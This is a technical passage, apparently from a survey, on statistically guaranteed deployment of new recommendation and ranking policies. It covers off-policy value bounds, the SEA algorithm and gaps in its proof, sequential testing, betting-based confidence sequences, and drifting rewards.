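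*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) gives the large-sample width of Maurer and Pontil's two-sided interval. At δ = 0.05, the interval extends 2.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for the usual normal approximation, so there is some room to narrow it. But the normal approximation has no guarantee for a particular sample size.

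*On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) examines how narrow such bounds can be in an experiment with two options. If an option has probability p, earlier Hoeffding-type intervals after n rounds are about as wide as if there were only np² observations, which is 10 for B after 1,000 rounds. The paper's intervals have an effective sample size of np, or 100, which is how often the baseline is expected to show B. The paper also proves that no valid interval can improve on this rate. The variance term of the empirical Bernstein bound already achieves it, so newer methods can gain constant factors, but a rare action will still take many rounds to evaluate.

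A company can get still tighter bounds by using approximate ones. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compared their bound with a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, and with the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. On simulated data with a heavy upper tail, their bound never failed in 100,000 trials, although a 5% failure rate was allowed. The bootstrap failed in about 5% of trials, so it wasted much less data, but its error rate can exceed δ for some distributions.

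### Missing actions, wrong propensities and large action sets

If a policy would take actions that the baseline never takes, its IPS estimate is too low on average, because the missing rewards count as zero. Thomas and colleagues show that the lower bound is still valid if rewards are not negative. The company may miss a good policy but is no more likely to adopt a bad one. However, an upper bound computed the same way can be too low. Doubly robust estimates use a model's predictions for the actions the baseline never takes. No logged reward can correct those predictions, so the guarantee then depends on the model.

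Not every learning algorithm leaves usable logs. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that upper-confidence-bound methods choose one action with certainty given the past, so their logs do not overlap with most other policies. Thompson sampling randomises, but its logs are useful only if the evaluator can compute the action probabilities. Overlap in theory may not be enough. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that the logging policy must have explored an action sufficiently before anyone can evaluate policies that use it.

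Wrong propensities are more dangerous, because they can raise the estimate. Suppose B's click rate is only 0.45, and the engine records a probability of 0.1 for B but a software error makes it show B 12% of the time. Always showing B would earn 0.45, less than the baseline's 0.494, but the expected IPS estimate is 0.12 × 10 × 0.45 = 0.54. With enough data, the bounds converge to this wrong number and the worse policy passes. Self-normalising would correct this error, which affects all of B's weights equally, but not an error that varies between queries.

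Some logs contain no propensities because the probabilities were never known. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of decisions by human annotators, where analysts have to estimate the probabilities with a model. The paper's estimator replaces the average of the weighted rewards with a formula in which very large values have almost no effect, including those that come from a propensity estimated too low. In a small test on heavy-tailed data with a true mean of 1, its mean squared error from 10 observations was 0.13, against 1.54 for the plain average, but its bias stayed near 0.16 even with 10,000 observations. A more stable estimate helps in comparing policies, but it does not restore a guarantee that relied on exact propensities.

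When the action set is very large, propensities are small and the log may contain none of the new policy's choices. If a baseline chose uniformly among the 3,628,800 orders of ten documents, a new policy with one fixed order per query would give each matching row a weight of 3,628,800. A log of a million rows would have about a 76% chance of containing no matches. If clicks depend only on which document comes first, the company can use the probability of the top document instead, and the largest weight falls to 10. If the rest of the order matters too, the estimate is biased. Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, learn from the logs which action features to use for such weights, aiming to minimize the total error from bias and variance.

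Large action sets also make it harder to find a good policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) shows that training by maximising an IPS estimate can get stuck on flat regions and at poor local optima, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Simpler training objectives led to better policies on datasets with up to a million actions, even though they were worse estimates of value. This is a reason to train with one formula and run the final test with another.

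All of these estimates also assume that future users resemble those in the log. If they don't, the bounds apply only to how the new policy would have performed in the past and may not hold once it is deployed.

### Keeping the training data out of the test

The bounds so far apply to a policy that somebody fixed before looking at the data. A policy trained on the same log can exploit its accidents. Suppose every context in the A/B example is unique, perhaps because it includes the user's exact history, although click rates do not depend on it. A flexible model can then memorise the log. Where the logged ranking got a click, its policy chooses that ranking, and where there was no click, it chooses the other one. Every failure gets weight 0. The expected IPS estimate on this log is

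0.9 × 0.5 × (1/0.9) + 0.1 × 0.7 × (1/0.1) = 1.2,

although no policy can earn more than 0.7. After 1,000 rounds, the supposed 95% lower bound is about 0.90.

Less extreme searches cause the same problem to a smaller degree. As with the ten coins earlier, the chances of error add up. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing just two candidates on the same data can raise the error probability to 2δ. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on that probability reaches 1, and training considers far more than 20 policies.

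*High Confidence Policy Improvement* puts one fifth of the data in a training set and four fifths in a test set. The algorithm searches the training set for a single candidate, preferring policies that it predicts will pass the later test. It then computes one lower bound for this candidate on the test set. If the bound reaches the required performance, the algorithm returns the candidate, and otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The guarantee holds however badly the candidate overfits the training set, because the test data had no influence on the choice. The split does mean a longer wait, since an A/B comparison that needs 3,100 test rows requires the company to log about 3,900 rounds in total.

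The test set loses this independence once its results influence later candidates. One version of the algorithm therefore discards its test data after adopting a policy. Thomas and colleagues recommended keeping the data in practice, because they expected their bounds to be cautious enough to outweigh the small dependence. Their experiments supported this, with bad policies approved in fewer than 0.6% of cases, but the proof does not cover reused test data. Even with fresh data, the chance of approving a bad policy grows with repeated tests. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad approval in k tests at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ.

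Splitting the data by time can waste less of it. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) trains a policy on the first t rows, compares it with the baseline on row t + 1, and repeats this through the whole log. Every row tests only policies trained without it, and nearly every row also helps train later policies. This estimates how much a company could gain over its baseline by learning a policy, which helps it decide whether the effort is worthwhile. To certify the particular policy it wants to deploy, the company still needs data that played no part in choosing that policy.

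## Deploying a new policy only after it passes a test

A company that can bound a new policy's value still needs a procedure for training, testing and deploying it. The Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), developed by Jagerman and colleagues, trains a candidate policy while another policy serves the users, and deploys the candidate when it passes a test.

### One round of SEA

SEA keeps two policies. The deployed policy π_d chooses what users see, and the candidate π_w has adjustable weights w. At the start, both are copies of the baseline and the log is empty. Each round then has five steps:

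1. A query x arrives, and the deployed policy draws a ranking a.
2. SEA logs the query, the ranking, the reward r and the propensity p, which is π_d(a | x).
3. It updates the candidate's weights: w ← w + η (r/p) ∇π_w(a | x).
4. From the whole log, it computes a lower bound on the candidate's value and an upper bound on the deployed policy's value, using the empirical Bernstein formula.
5. If the candidate's lower bound is at least the deployed policy's upper bound, the candidate takes over.

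In step 3, the gradient ∇π_w(a | x) is the direction of change in the weights w that raises the probability of the ranking just shown fastest, and η sets the step size. A click makes that ranking more likely, and a round without a click changes nothing. Dividing by p corrects for how often the deployed policy shows each ranking. In the earlier example, 100 users produce on average 45 clicks on A and 7 on B, so without this correction the candidate would move towards A, the worse ranking. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 turns those counts into 50 and 70, so the candidate moves towards B.

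After a swap, the candidate keeps training from the same weights. Old rows stay in the log with the propensities recorded at the time, so one log can hold data from several policies.

### How a swap leads to exploration

Until the first swap, SEA is a form of offline learning, because users see only what the baseline shows them. A swap changes what goes into the log. Suppose the baseline shows ranking C to one user in 100, and the first candidate to pass shows it to 30. Data on C then arrive 30 times as fast, and SEA's estimates for later candidates that use C can be much more precise. Jagerman and colleagues expect this exploration to be well directed, since a policy that has passed the test probably favours good actions.

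Jagerman (2020), in *Efficient, Safe and Adaptive Learning from User Interactions*, adds the assumption, missing from the original paper, that the baseline gives some probability to every action the new policy may take. Under this assumption, replacing the baseline with the new policy can make rare actions common but cannot introduce actions the baseline never takes.

Without the assumption, the first test is still cautious if rewards are never negative, but the next test is less reliable. The deployed policy is now the one with new actions, and the upper bound on its value can be too low because the old rows lack those actions. A worse candidate that avoids the new actions could then pass.

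Each later test compares the candidate with the latest deployed policy, not with the original baseline. If every swap is correct, each deployed policy is at least as good as the one it replaced, and therefore at least as good as the baseline. But a mistaken swap lowers the standard for the next candidate, and SEA has no rule for going back to the baseline.

Daedalus, the earlier algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, can return to a previous policy. It keeps a list of approved policies, including the initial one, and always uses the one with the highest estimated value. If it approves a bad policy by mistake, it stops using that policy once new data lower its estimate below another approved policy's. In the basic version, a new policy must pass a test against the initial policy's performance, which is a fixed standard. Daedalus compares the new policy with the one in use only by point estimate,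 so it can replace a very good policy with one that is merely better than the initial policy.

### The theorem and its proof

Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any time t, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, SEA will not deploy a policy whose expected reward is lower than that of the policy in use. Write L for a lower bound and U for an upper bound. If both bounds are correct when SEA makes a swap, then

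V(π_w) ≥ L(π_w) ≥ U(π_d) ≥ V(π_d).

The outer inequalities hold because the bounds are correct, and the middle one is the deployment test. A worse policy can therefore take over only if at least one bound is wrong. Each is wrong with probability at most δ, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 2δ. The experiments use δ = 0.05, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 90%.

The published proof treats each pair of bounds as an interval that misses the true value with probability at most δ, but the formula guarantees this for only one end of the interval at a time. The conclusion still holds because a bad swap can happen only if the candidate's lower bound is too high or the deployed policy's upper bound is too low.

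### Where the proof falls short of the promise

The same paper calls an algorithm safe if its average reward is at least the baseline's at every round, but the theorem concerns a single deployment decision. The paper does not discuss this difference, though it is easy to find cases where SEA decides correctly and still violates the definition.

The earlier policy earns 0.6 on nine tenths of queries and 0.05 on the rest, while the baseline earns 0.5 on all of them. The policy's value is 0.545, so deploying it is correct. At the first swap, SEA has no surplus over the baseline because it has only used the baseline until then. Each good query then adds 0.1 to the surplus, and each bad one subtracts 0.45. If any of the first five queries is bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, the total expected reward falls below the baseline's. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it averages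 over all queries, regardless of the order in which they arrive. As noted earlier, randomness in the clicks can also violate the definition.

Over a longer run, the higher average reward increases the total reward, but only if every policy swap so far was correct. SEA runs its test after every round, and the theorem's probability applies to each test separately. With δ = 0.05, adding up the failure probabilities allowed for each test leaves no guarantee after ten rounds. The method of Kazerouni and colleagues avoids this problem because its confidence sets contain the true reward parameters at all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

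The proof also requires test data that was not used in training. SEA has none, because step 3 trains the candidate on a row and step 4 evaluates it on the same row. Jagerman and colleagues do not mention this problem. Thomas and colleagues note that when Daedalus reuses its test data, its guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy. By the same reasoning, SEA's guarantee is not exact even for the first change, because its first candidate was trained on every row used to test it.

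The practical effect is hard to judge. SEA takes one gradient step per row, so it can memorise much less of the log than the extreme example given earlier, and Jagerman and colleagues observed no bad swaps in their experiments. But one of their text datasets has 62,060 features and 20 classes. A linear policy with a weight for each combination has about 1.2 million weights, enough to fit many chance patterns in a log of a few thousand rows. Holding out part of the log for a single test, as described earlier, would avoid the problem.

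### Testing every round without rereading the log

Each click changes the candidate policy, which changes the weighted reward of every earlier row in the log. A simple implementation therefore rereads the entire log each round. The total number of row calculations grows with the square of the number of rounds, reaching about 500 billion over a million rounds.

Jagerman and colleagues avoid this by separating the part of the estimate that changes from the part that doesn't. For each combination of action a and context x, SEA keeps a running sum W(a, x) of all the values r/p logged for that combination. The estimate after t rounds is then

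V̂(π) = (1/t) Σ π(a | x) W(a, x),

where the sum runs over combinations with a non-zero entry. A new row changes only one entry, and a new candidate changes only the probabilities π(a | x). The variance needs a second table with the sums of (r/p)².

With 1,000 possible queries and ten rankings for each, the table has at most 10,000 entries, and a million tests take at most 10 billion calculations instead of 500 billion. The table saves many calculations when the log has many more rows than the table has entries. Jagerman and colleagues consider this condition realistic because logs are usually much longer than the lists of users and items. But the table needs an entry for each user-item pair, and a million users and 1,000 items make a billion pairs. If every context is unique, the table only saves the calculations for rows without clicks. Testing once a day would also reduce the number of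 calculations, and it would give SEA fewer chances to make a mistake.

### The same algorithm without the bounds

Jagerman and colleagues also tested the Boundless Safe Exploration Algorithm (BSEA). It follows the same steps as SEA but deploys the candidate as soon as its estimated value is at least that of the deployed policy. They include it to represent common industrial practice, in which a company regularly deploys a new policy after a successful evaluation on held-out data. BSEA, however, holds out no data, so its estimates, like SEA's, can be too favourable to the candidate.

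Suppose A gets a click 50% of the time and B 45%, and the candidate policy always shows B, which makes it worse than the baseline by 0.045 clicks per round. After 1,000 rounds, there is still about a one in four chance that the candidate's estimate is higher than the baseline's, and BSEA would then adopt the candidate. SEA would adopt it only if its estimate were higher by about 0.3, which is more than five standard errors above the true difference and so very unlikely to occur by chance.

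SEA's strict test also delays good policies. In the experiments, BSEA often deployed improvements earlier than SEA and never fell below the baseline, although it doesn't guarantee staying above it. BSEA's candidates started as copies of the baseline and changed gradually, so it was less likely to deploy a very bad policy than in this example.

### SEA compared with conservative linear UCB

The main alternative at the time was conservative linear UCB (CLUCB), by Kazerouni and colleagues, which decides in every round whether its budget allows an uncertain action. Jagerman and colleagues object that CLUCB works only when rewards are linear in known features, and that it must solve a constrained optimisation problem each time it chooses an action. SEA needs only a gradient and two bounds, so it can also train neural networks or decision trees.

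CLUCB's optimisation is easy when there are few actions, because its confidence set is an ellipsoid, which gives short formulas for the highest and lowest plausible rewards of each action. A large number of features is a more serious obstacle, because the method stores a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. For a text dataset with 47,236 features, that matrix has 2.2 billion entries. Ranking is also difficult because the method must search through millions of possible orders.

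CLUCB has an advantage in exploration because its budget eventually lets it try something uncertain, and Kazerouni and colleagues prove a bound on its regret. SEA has no such bound, and Jagerman and colleagues admit that it "cannot guarantee that it will explore new actions beyond the initial deployed policy". If no candidate ever passes, the baseline is never replaced, which happened on some of their datasets when clicks were close to random.

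A better policy can take a very long time to pass the test. If B's click rate were 51% instead of 70%, the policy that always shows B would need about 680,000 rounds to pass, compared with 3,100 in the original example. A company can shorten the wait by accepting a larger δ, but the time saved doesn't justify the weaker guarantee. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.2 reduces the 3,100 rounds to about 1,900, while the theorem's guarantee for each decision falls from 90% to 60%.

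### Later versions of the test

SEA's two separate bounds waste especially large amounts of data after the first swap, when the candidate and the deployed policy are often similar. Suppose the deployed policy shows B to 70% of users and the candidate would show it to 80%, gaining 0.02 clicks per round. With data from the deployed policy alone, the candidate needs about 20,000 rounds to pass SEA's test. With a single bound on the difference, it needs about 850, because most of the noise affects both estimates equally and cancels.

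Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2021), in *Robust Generalization and Safe Query-Specialization in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, use such a bound to choose between the production ranker, a general model and rankings memorised for individual queries. In one simulation with noisy clicks, their method deployed new models with a tenth of the data that SEA's bounds required. They prove that the single bound is tighter when the two estimates are positively correlated, as estimates from the same clicks usually are. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the standard deviation of a difference never exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. A single bound is therefore no wider than two separate ones, whatever the correlation.

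Oosterhuis and de Rijke's method also reserves part of the log for choosing between models, which SEA does not do. After the test, however, it retrains the winning model on the whole log and deploys the result. They assume that the extra data improve the model, which is reasonable, but the deployed policy is not exactly the one that passed the test.

In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) describe gated deployment, which holds a fixed candidate policy in a staging area while the current policy collects data. Their bounds on the difference in value between the two policies are anytime-valid, so the company can check them after every round. It deploys the candidate once the lower bound rises above zero and discards it if the upper bound falls below zero. SEA has no rule for discarding a candidate.

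They compared gated deployment with a live A/B test on an image-classification problem where the candidate policy was better by about 0.17. Gated deployment needed 657 rounds. The A/B test needed 440 and used the candidate in half of them. If the candidate had been worse, the A/B test would still have used it for 220 rounds, while gated deployment would not have used it at all. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend this kind of monitoring to logs from a bandit algorithm that is still learning.

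All these methods train a policy first and then decide whether it may replace the current one. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) moves the comparison with the production policy into training by optimising a bound on the new ranking policy's performance instead of an estimate of it.

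## Keeping the guarantee when the data are checked again and again

SEA runs its deployment test after every round. When δ = 0.05, its theorem bounds the failure probability of each test by 0.10, and these bounds add up to 1 after ten tests.

### How the errors build up

The true chance of error is smaller than the sum because successive checks use nearly the same data. If the rows are independent, the averages after s rounds and after t rounds have a correlation of √(s/t). For 1,000 and 1,001 rounds this is 0.9995, so the second check adds hardly any new chance of error. For 1,000 and 100,000 rounds it is 0.1, so the later check is almost independent of the earlier one.

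*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the resulting error rates for trials that compare two equally good treatments. A single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. Ten equally spaced tests on the accumulating data do so 19% of the time, well below the 50% obtained by adding their individual error rates. The error rate rises to 37% with 100 tests and 53% with 1,000, and approaches 100% with unlimited testing. In a simulated school trial in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 looks at the data gave an error rate of 37.6%, close to Pocock's figure.

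Companies make this mistake easily because their software shows results live. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, reproduce the dashboard of a commercial A/B test in which both groups received the same treatment. The line still rose above the 95% significance threshold at one point, and a user watching it could have stopped the test there and announced a winner. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that such stopping is hard to detect from the data alone, without knowing how the experimenter decided when to stop.

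In large samples at δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein bound allows a deviation of about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.96 in Pocock's tests, so its chance of error grows more slowly with repeated checks. But if the checks continue indefinitely, the sample average will eventually differ from the true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

A wrong bound doesn't always lead to a bad deployment. If the candidate is much worse than the current policy, only a large error can make it pass, and large errors become unlikely as the log grows. If it is only slightly worse, it will almost certainly pass eventually, but each round then loses little reward. The company doesn't know which case applies, so it needs a limit on the total error that holds in both.

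### Spending δ in shrinking portions

When the number of checks is fixed in advance, a stricter threshold for each check is enough to keep the guarantee. For ten checks and a total error of δ = 5%, Pocock's threshold is 1.06% per check. This is about twice the 0.5% obtained by dividing δ by ten, because Pocock's method accounts for the correlation between checks. He applied it to a lymphoma trial with five analyses, where a p-value had to be below 1.58% to count as significant. The p-value at the last analysis was below 5% but not below 1.58%, so he called the better response to one drug combination interesting but inconclusive.

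SEA has no last round. It can still keep the total error below δ by giving check number t the portion

δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the portions add up to exactly δ. With δ = 0.05, the first check gets 0.030, the tenth 0.0003 and the thousandth 0.00000003. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses this schedule with Hoeffding's inequality, and *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) uses it for estimates of treatment effects. The schedule works regardless of how the checks depend on one another. It also allows a different candidate at each check, as long as the test data played no part in choosing that candidate, a condition SEA doesn't meet.

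Keeping the guarantee under repeated checks requires wider bounds. For the coin, Hoeffding's radius after 1,000 flips rises from 0.043 to 0.095. In the example of rankings A and B, the policy that always shows B now passes after about 20,000 rounds instead of 3,100.

Most of this delay comes from checks that the company could skip. If it tests once every 1,000 rounds and splits δ over those tests, B first passes after 7,000 rounds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recommends checking only when the sample size reaches a power of two, which makes the interval narrow at close to the best possible rate. For the coin, the tenth such check comes at 1,024 flips and gives a radius of 0.066, but the next update doesn't come until 2,048 flips.

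### Confidence sequences and betting

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for an unknown quantity θ such that

P(θ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees only that, for each t separately, θ is in Cₜ with probability at least 1 − δ. Splitting δ over the checks produces a confidence sequence, but its intervals are wider than necessary because this method adds the error probabilities of neighbouring checks as if the errors never occurred together. The betting argument mentioned earlier avoids this.

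Suppose somebody believes that always showing B has a value of v = 0.52, the same as the baseline. A bettor who thinks it is higher starts with one unit of money. The weighted reward Xₜ is 10 for a click on B and 0 otherwise, and each round multiplies her money by

1 + λ(Xₜ − v),

where λ is her stake. With λ = 0.03, a click on B multiplies her money by 1.2844, and any other round multiplies it by 0.9844. If the value really is 0.52, a click on B has probability 0.052, and the expected multiplier is

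0.052 × 1.2844 + 0.948 × 0.9844 = 1.

The game is fair, so she can't expect to gain. She may change λ using the results of earlier rounds, but she must set it before seeing the next result. It may not exceed 1/v, so that her money never becomes negative. Her money is a nonnegative martingale, meaning that it never falls below zero and that its expected value after the next round, given everything so far, is what she has now.

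A fair game brings her to 1/δ with probability at most δ. This follows from Ville's inequality, from 1939. The proof assumes that she stops playing as soon as she has 1/δ. Stopping doesn't make a fair game profitable, so her expected money is still 1 after any number of rounds. If q is the probability that she has reached 1/δ by then, her expected money is at least q/δ, so q/δ ≤ 1 and q ≤ δ. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it also holds for an endless game.

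B's true click rate is 0.7, so the game is in her favour. Her money reaches 20, which is 1/0.05, after about 1,030 rounds of typical growth, and she can then rule out 0.52 and every lower rate. The empirical Bernstein bound needs about 2,300 rounds to rule out 0.52, even with a single planned check. But the stake of 0.03 happens to suit this problem, and a bettor who has to learn a good stake from the data will take longer.

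To get an interval, a statistician runs one such game for every possible value v and keeps the values for which the bettor's money has never reached 1/δ. The interval misses the true value only if the money reaches 1/δ in the game for that value, so δ doesn't need to be divided among the values.

With a confidence sequence, the guarantee holds even if the stopping time depends on the data, because when all the intervals are correct, so is the one at the stopping time. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves the converse, that only a confidence sequence keeps the guarantee under every stopping rule. If the intervals had more than a δ chance of ever being wrong, stopping at the first wrong interval would break the guarantee.

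Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, measured what this freedom costs. One of their constructions stays within twice the width of the usual normal interval while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000. They also give a simple formula, which for the coin has the radius

0.85 √( [ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)] / t ).

After 1,000 flips this margin is 0.065, compared with 0.043 for a single planned check and 0.095 for splitting the error probability over every flip. The double logarithm hardly grows, and no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate. If a trial is certain to end after a few planned checks, it doesn't need a guarantee that holds after every observation, and methods like Pocock's need less data.

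### When the logging policy learns from the data

Karampatziakis and colleagues were the first to build such sequences for policy values. Their theorem assumes independent rounds, rewards between 0 and 1, and a fixed logging policy. Their bettor also places a second stake on the importance weights, which must average 1. This corrects for chance variation in how often B appeared, much as self-normalising does. In 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 rows each, the error rate approached the permitted 5% from below, whereas without the second stake the intervals were too cautious. They have no theorem about the width of the intervals.

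Requiring a fixed logging policy is a serious restriction, because a learning algorithm's logs have their own biases. Suppose an engine shows ranking B, with a true click rate of 0.3, to one user. If that user clicks, the engine shows B to one more user, and otherwise it drops B. The recorded click rate is 0 with probability 0.7. After a first click, it averages (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. The expected recorded rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 instead of 0.3, because the engine stops collecting data on B when the first user doesn't click.

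Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow the logging policy to change after every round based on all earlier results. The weights remove the bias as long as B always has some chance of being shown. If the engine shows B to the second user with probability 0.9 after a click and 0.1 otherwise, the weight is 1/0.9 or 10, and the expected weighted reward is 0.3 either way. The bettor's next bet is therefore fair regardless of earlier results, which is all that Ville's inequality requires.

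Their theorems require rewards between 0 and 1, exact propensities, and overlap in every round. The largest possible weight may be unknown or even unlimited. Their simplest lower bound, without a reward model, is

average weighted reward − [ √(2.13 ℓV + 1.76 ℓ²) + 1.33 ℓ² ] / t, with ℓ = 2 ln(ln V + 1) + ln(1.65/δ).

V is the sum of the squared differences between each weighted reward and the average of the earlier ones, where that average is capped at 1. If the sum is less than 1, V is set to 1. The table applies the formula to the A/B example, using δ = 0.05 for each bound and expected values throughout.

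| Lower bound for "always B" | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Rounds until it passes the baseline's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein, one planned check | 0.39 | 0.62 | 3,100 |
| Empirical Bernstein, δ split over every round | 0 | 0.48 | 20,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, δ split over every 1,000th round | 0.37 | 0.57 | 7,000 |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues' formula | 0.28 | 0.58 | 6,900 |

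In this example, a company that checks only every 1,000 rounds loses almost nothing with the simple repair. The formula's advantage is that the company can check at any time. In the simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, their other bounds, which need a computer search instead of a formula, were much tighter. A good reward model narrowed the intervals further in long logs but widened them early on.

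A valid bound may still be useless if the learner's probability of choosing an action falls too quickly. Suppose the probability of showing B in round t falls like 1/t. The weights then grow like t and V grows like t², so the term √V/t stops shrinking and the interval, though still correct, never becomes narrow. A learner that keeps a minimum probability for each action, as epsilon-greedy does, avoids this.

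### Choosing among many candidates

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) builds on the bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues to choose among m candidate policies, all fixed in advance. Each candidate gets a confidence sequence with failure probability δ/m, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every sequence contains its candidate's true value at all times. The procedure drops a candidate once its upper bound falls below another candidate's lower bound, and stops when one remains.

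The best policy survives whenever the bounds are correct. Its upper bound is at least its own value, which is at least every other policy's value, and therefore at least every other lower bound. The number of rounds needed to find it grows like

[ln m + ln ln(1/Δ)] / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best values. Extra candidates are therefore cheap, since going from 10 to 1,000 only triples ln m, while halving the gap roughly quadruples the whole expression.

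Molitor's simulations compare this procedure with an experiment whose length is planned for a particular gap. The procedure needed about 20% less data on average when the true gap was 25% larger than planned, and 60% to 80% less when it was two to three times larger. It can stop as soon as the difference is clear, instead of having to run to a planned end.

He also reanalysed an experiment in which a contextual bandit assigned 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria to treatments meant to stop them from sharing misinformation. The procedure compared eight policies, each of which gave everybody the same treatment. It dropped two after about 1,000 users, a third at 4,000, a fourth at 11,000, and the control policy, which corresponds to a company's baseline, at 13,000. Three policies remained at the end, so the experiment did not identify a single best one. But the procedure could drop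 the control only because another policy had passed the deployment test against it, so a company that only wanted something better than its baseline could have switched at that point.

### When rewards drift

Molitor assumes that each policy's value stays constant, and he warns that novelty or fatigue can break this assumption. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also give bounds, including the formula above, that allow values to change in any way. When values drift, these bounds cover only the policy's average value from the first round until now. The betting bounds for constant values don't reliably cover even that average. In a simulation with a sudden change at round 1,000, they missed the true average, while the bounds designed for drift contained it. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives a tighter formula for the same running average.

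A policy's average advantage since the first round can stay positive after the policy has become worse than the baseline. Suppose the baseline serves users for 7,000 rounds, and the company estimates that "always B" would have got 0.18 more clicks per round, so it deploys that policy. Users then tire of B, and its click rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The baseline, which shows B to one user in ten, would now get 0.48, so the new policy is worse by 0.18. The average difference since the first round still stays positive for another 7,000 rounds, during which the company loses 1,260 clicks. The earlier advantage doesn't make up for this loss, because it was only an estimate of what B would have got.

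The company could use only recent rows, but there may be too few of them. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) combines a small amount of new data with older data to estimate a policy's current value. Even a perfect estimate of the current value does not determine the policy's future value. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future value could be anything between the best and worst possible outcomes, regardless of the data. Any guarantee about the future therefore needs an assumption about how the environment changes.

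One such assumption is that the difference between two policies changes by at most ε per round. The average difference over the last n rounds then lies within ε(n + 1)/2 of the difference in the next round, so the company can subtract this amount from its lower bound. For B, with a single planned check on the difference and ε = 0.00001, the wait rises only from about 2,200 rounds to 2,500. With ε = 0.0001, which allows a change of 0.1 in 1,000 rounds, no amount of data is enough. The statistical error shrinks as rows are added, but the allowance for drift grows, and their sum never falls below 0.29, which is more than B's advantage of 0.18.

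Chandak and colleagues consider speed limits too loose for problems with long chains of decisions, so they assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, such as a sum of waves. Their algorithm estimates how a candidate would have done in each past period, extends the trend into the future and applies the deployment test to the forecasts. The intervals come from a bootstrap, so they are approximate. The method also assumes that performance doesn't jump suddenly and that the algorithm's own actions don't cause the drift. The second assumption would fail in the example above if users tired of B because they had seen it too often.

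Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) use repeating patterns to estimate a policy's future value in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*. To estimate the value next Saturday, their method gives extra weight to rows from earlier Saturdays and uses a reward model to predict how next Saturday will differ from them. If the log covers all days equally, each Saturday row gets an additional weight of 7, so the estimate is noisier than one that uses the whole week. The estimate is unbiased if the model correctly predicts the remaining differences between Saturdays. In their experiments, it was substantially more accurate than methods that ignore such patterns. But they analyze only its bias and variance and don't prove a lower bound that a deployment test could use. Nobody can tell from a log whether next Saturday will resemble the earlier ones.

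## Training the new policy to stay close to the baseline

If a candidate fails SEA's test, users keep getting the baseline and don't benefit from the training. An alternative is to use the lower bound during training, so that the learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound from all those it can represent. While data are scarce, that policy resembles the baseline, because estimates are least noisy for policies similar to the baseline. As the log grows, the bounds tighten and the learner can choose policies that differ more from the baseline.

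### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, gave this approach its name and its standard form. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learner chooses the policy that maximises

V̂(π) − λ √( S²(π) / n ).

V̂(π) is the clipped propensity-weighted estimate of the policy's value, S²(π) is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

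In the example of rankings A and B, the baseline shows B to 10% of users. Suppose the learner can choose any other share, and λ is 2.72, which matches the variance term of the empirical Bernstein bound at δ = 0.05. Using expected values, the objective selects these policies:

| Logged rounds | Share of users who would see B |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 38% |
| 1,340 or more | 100% |

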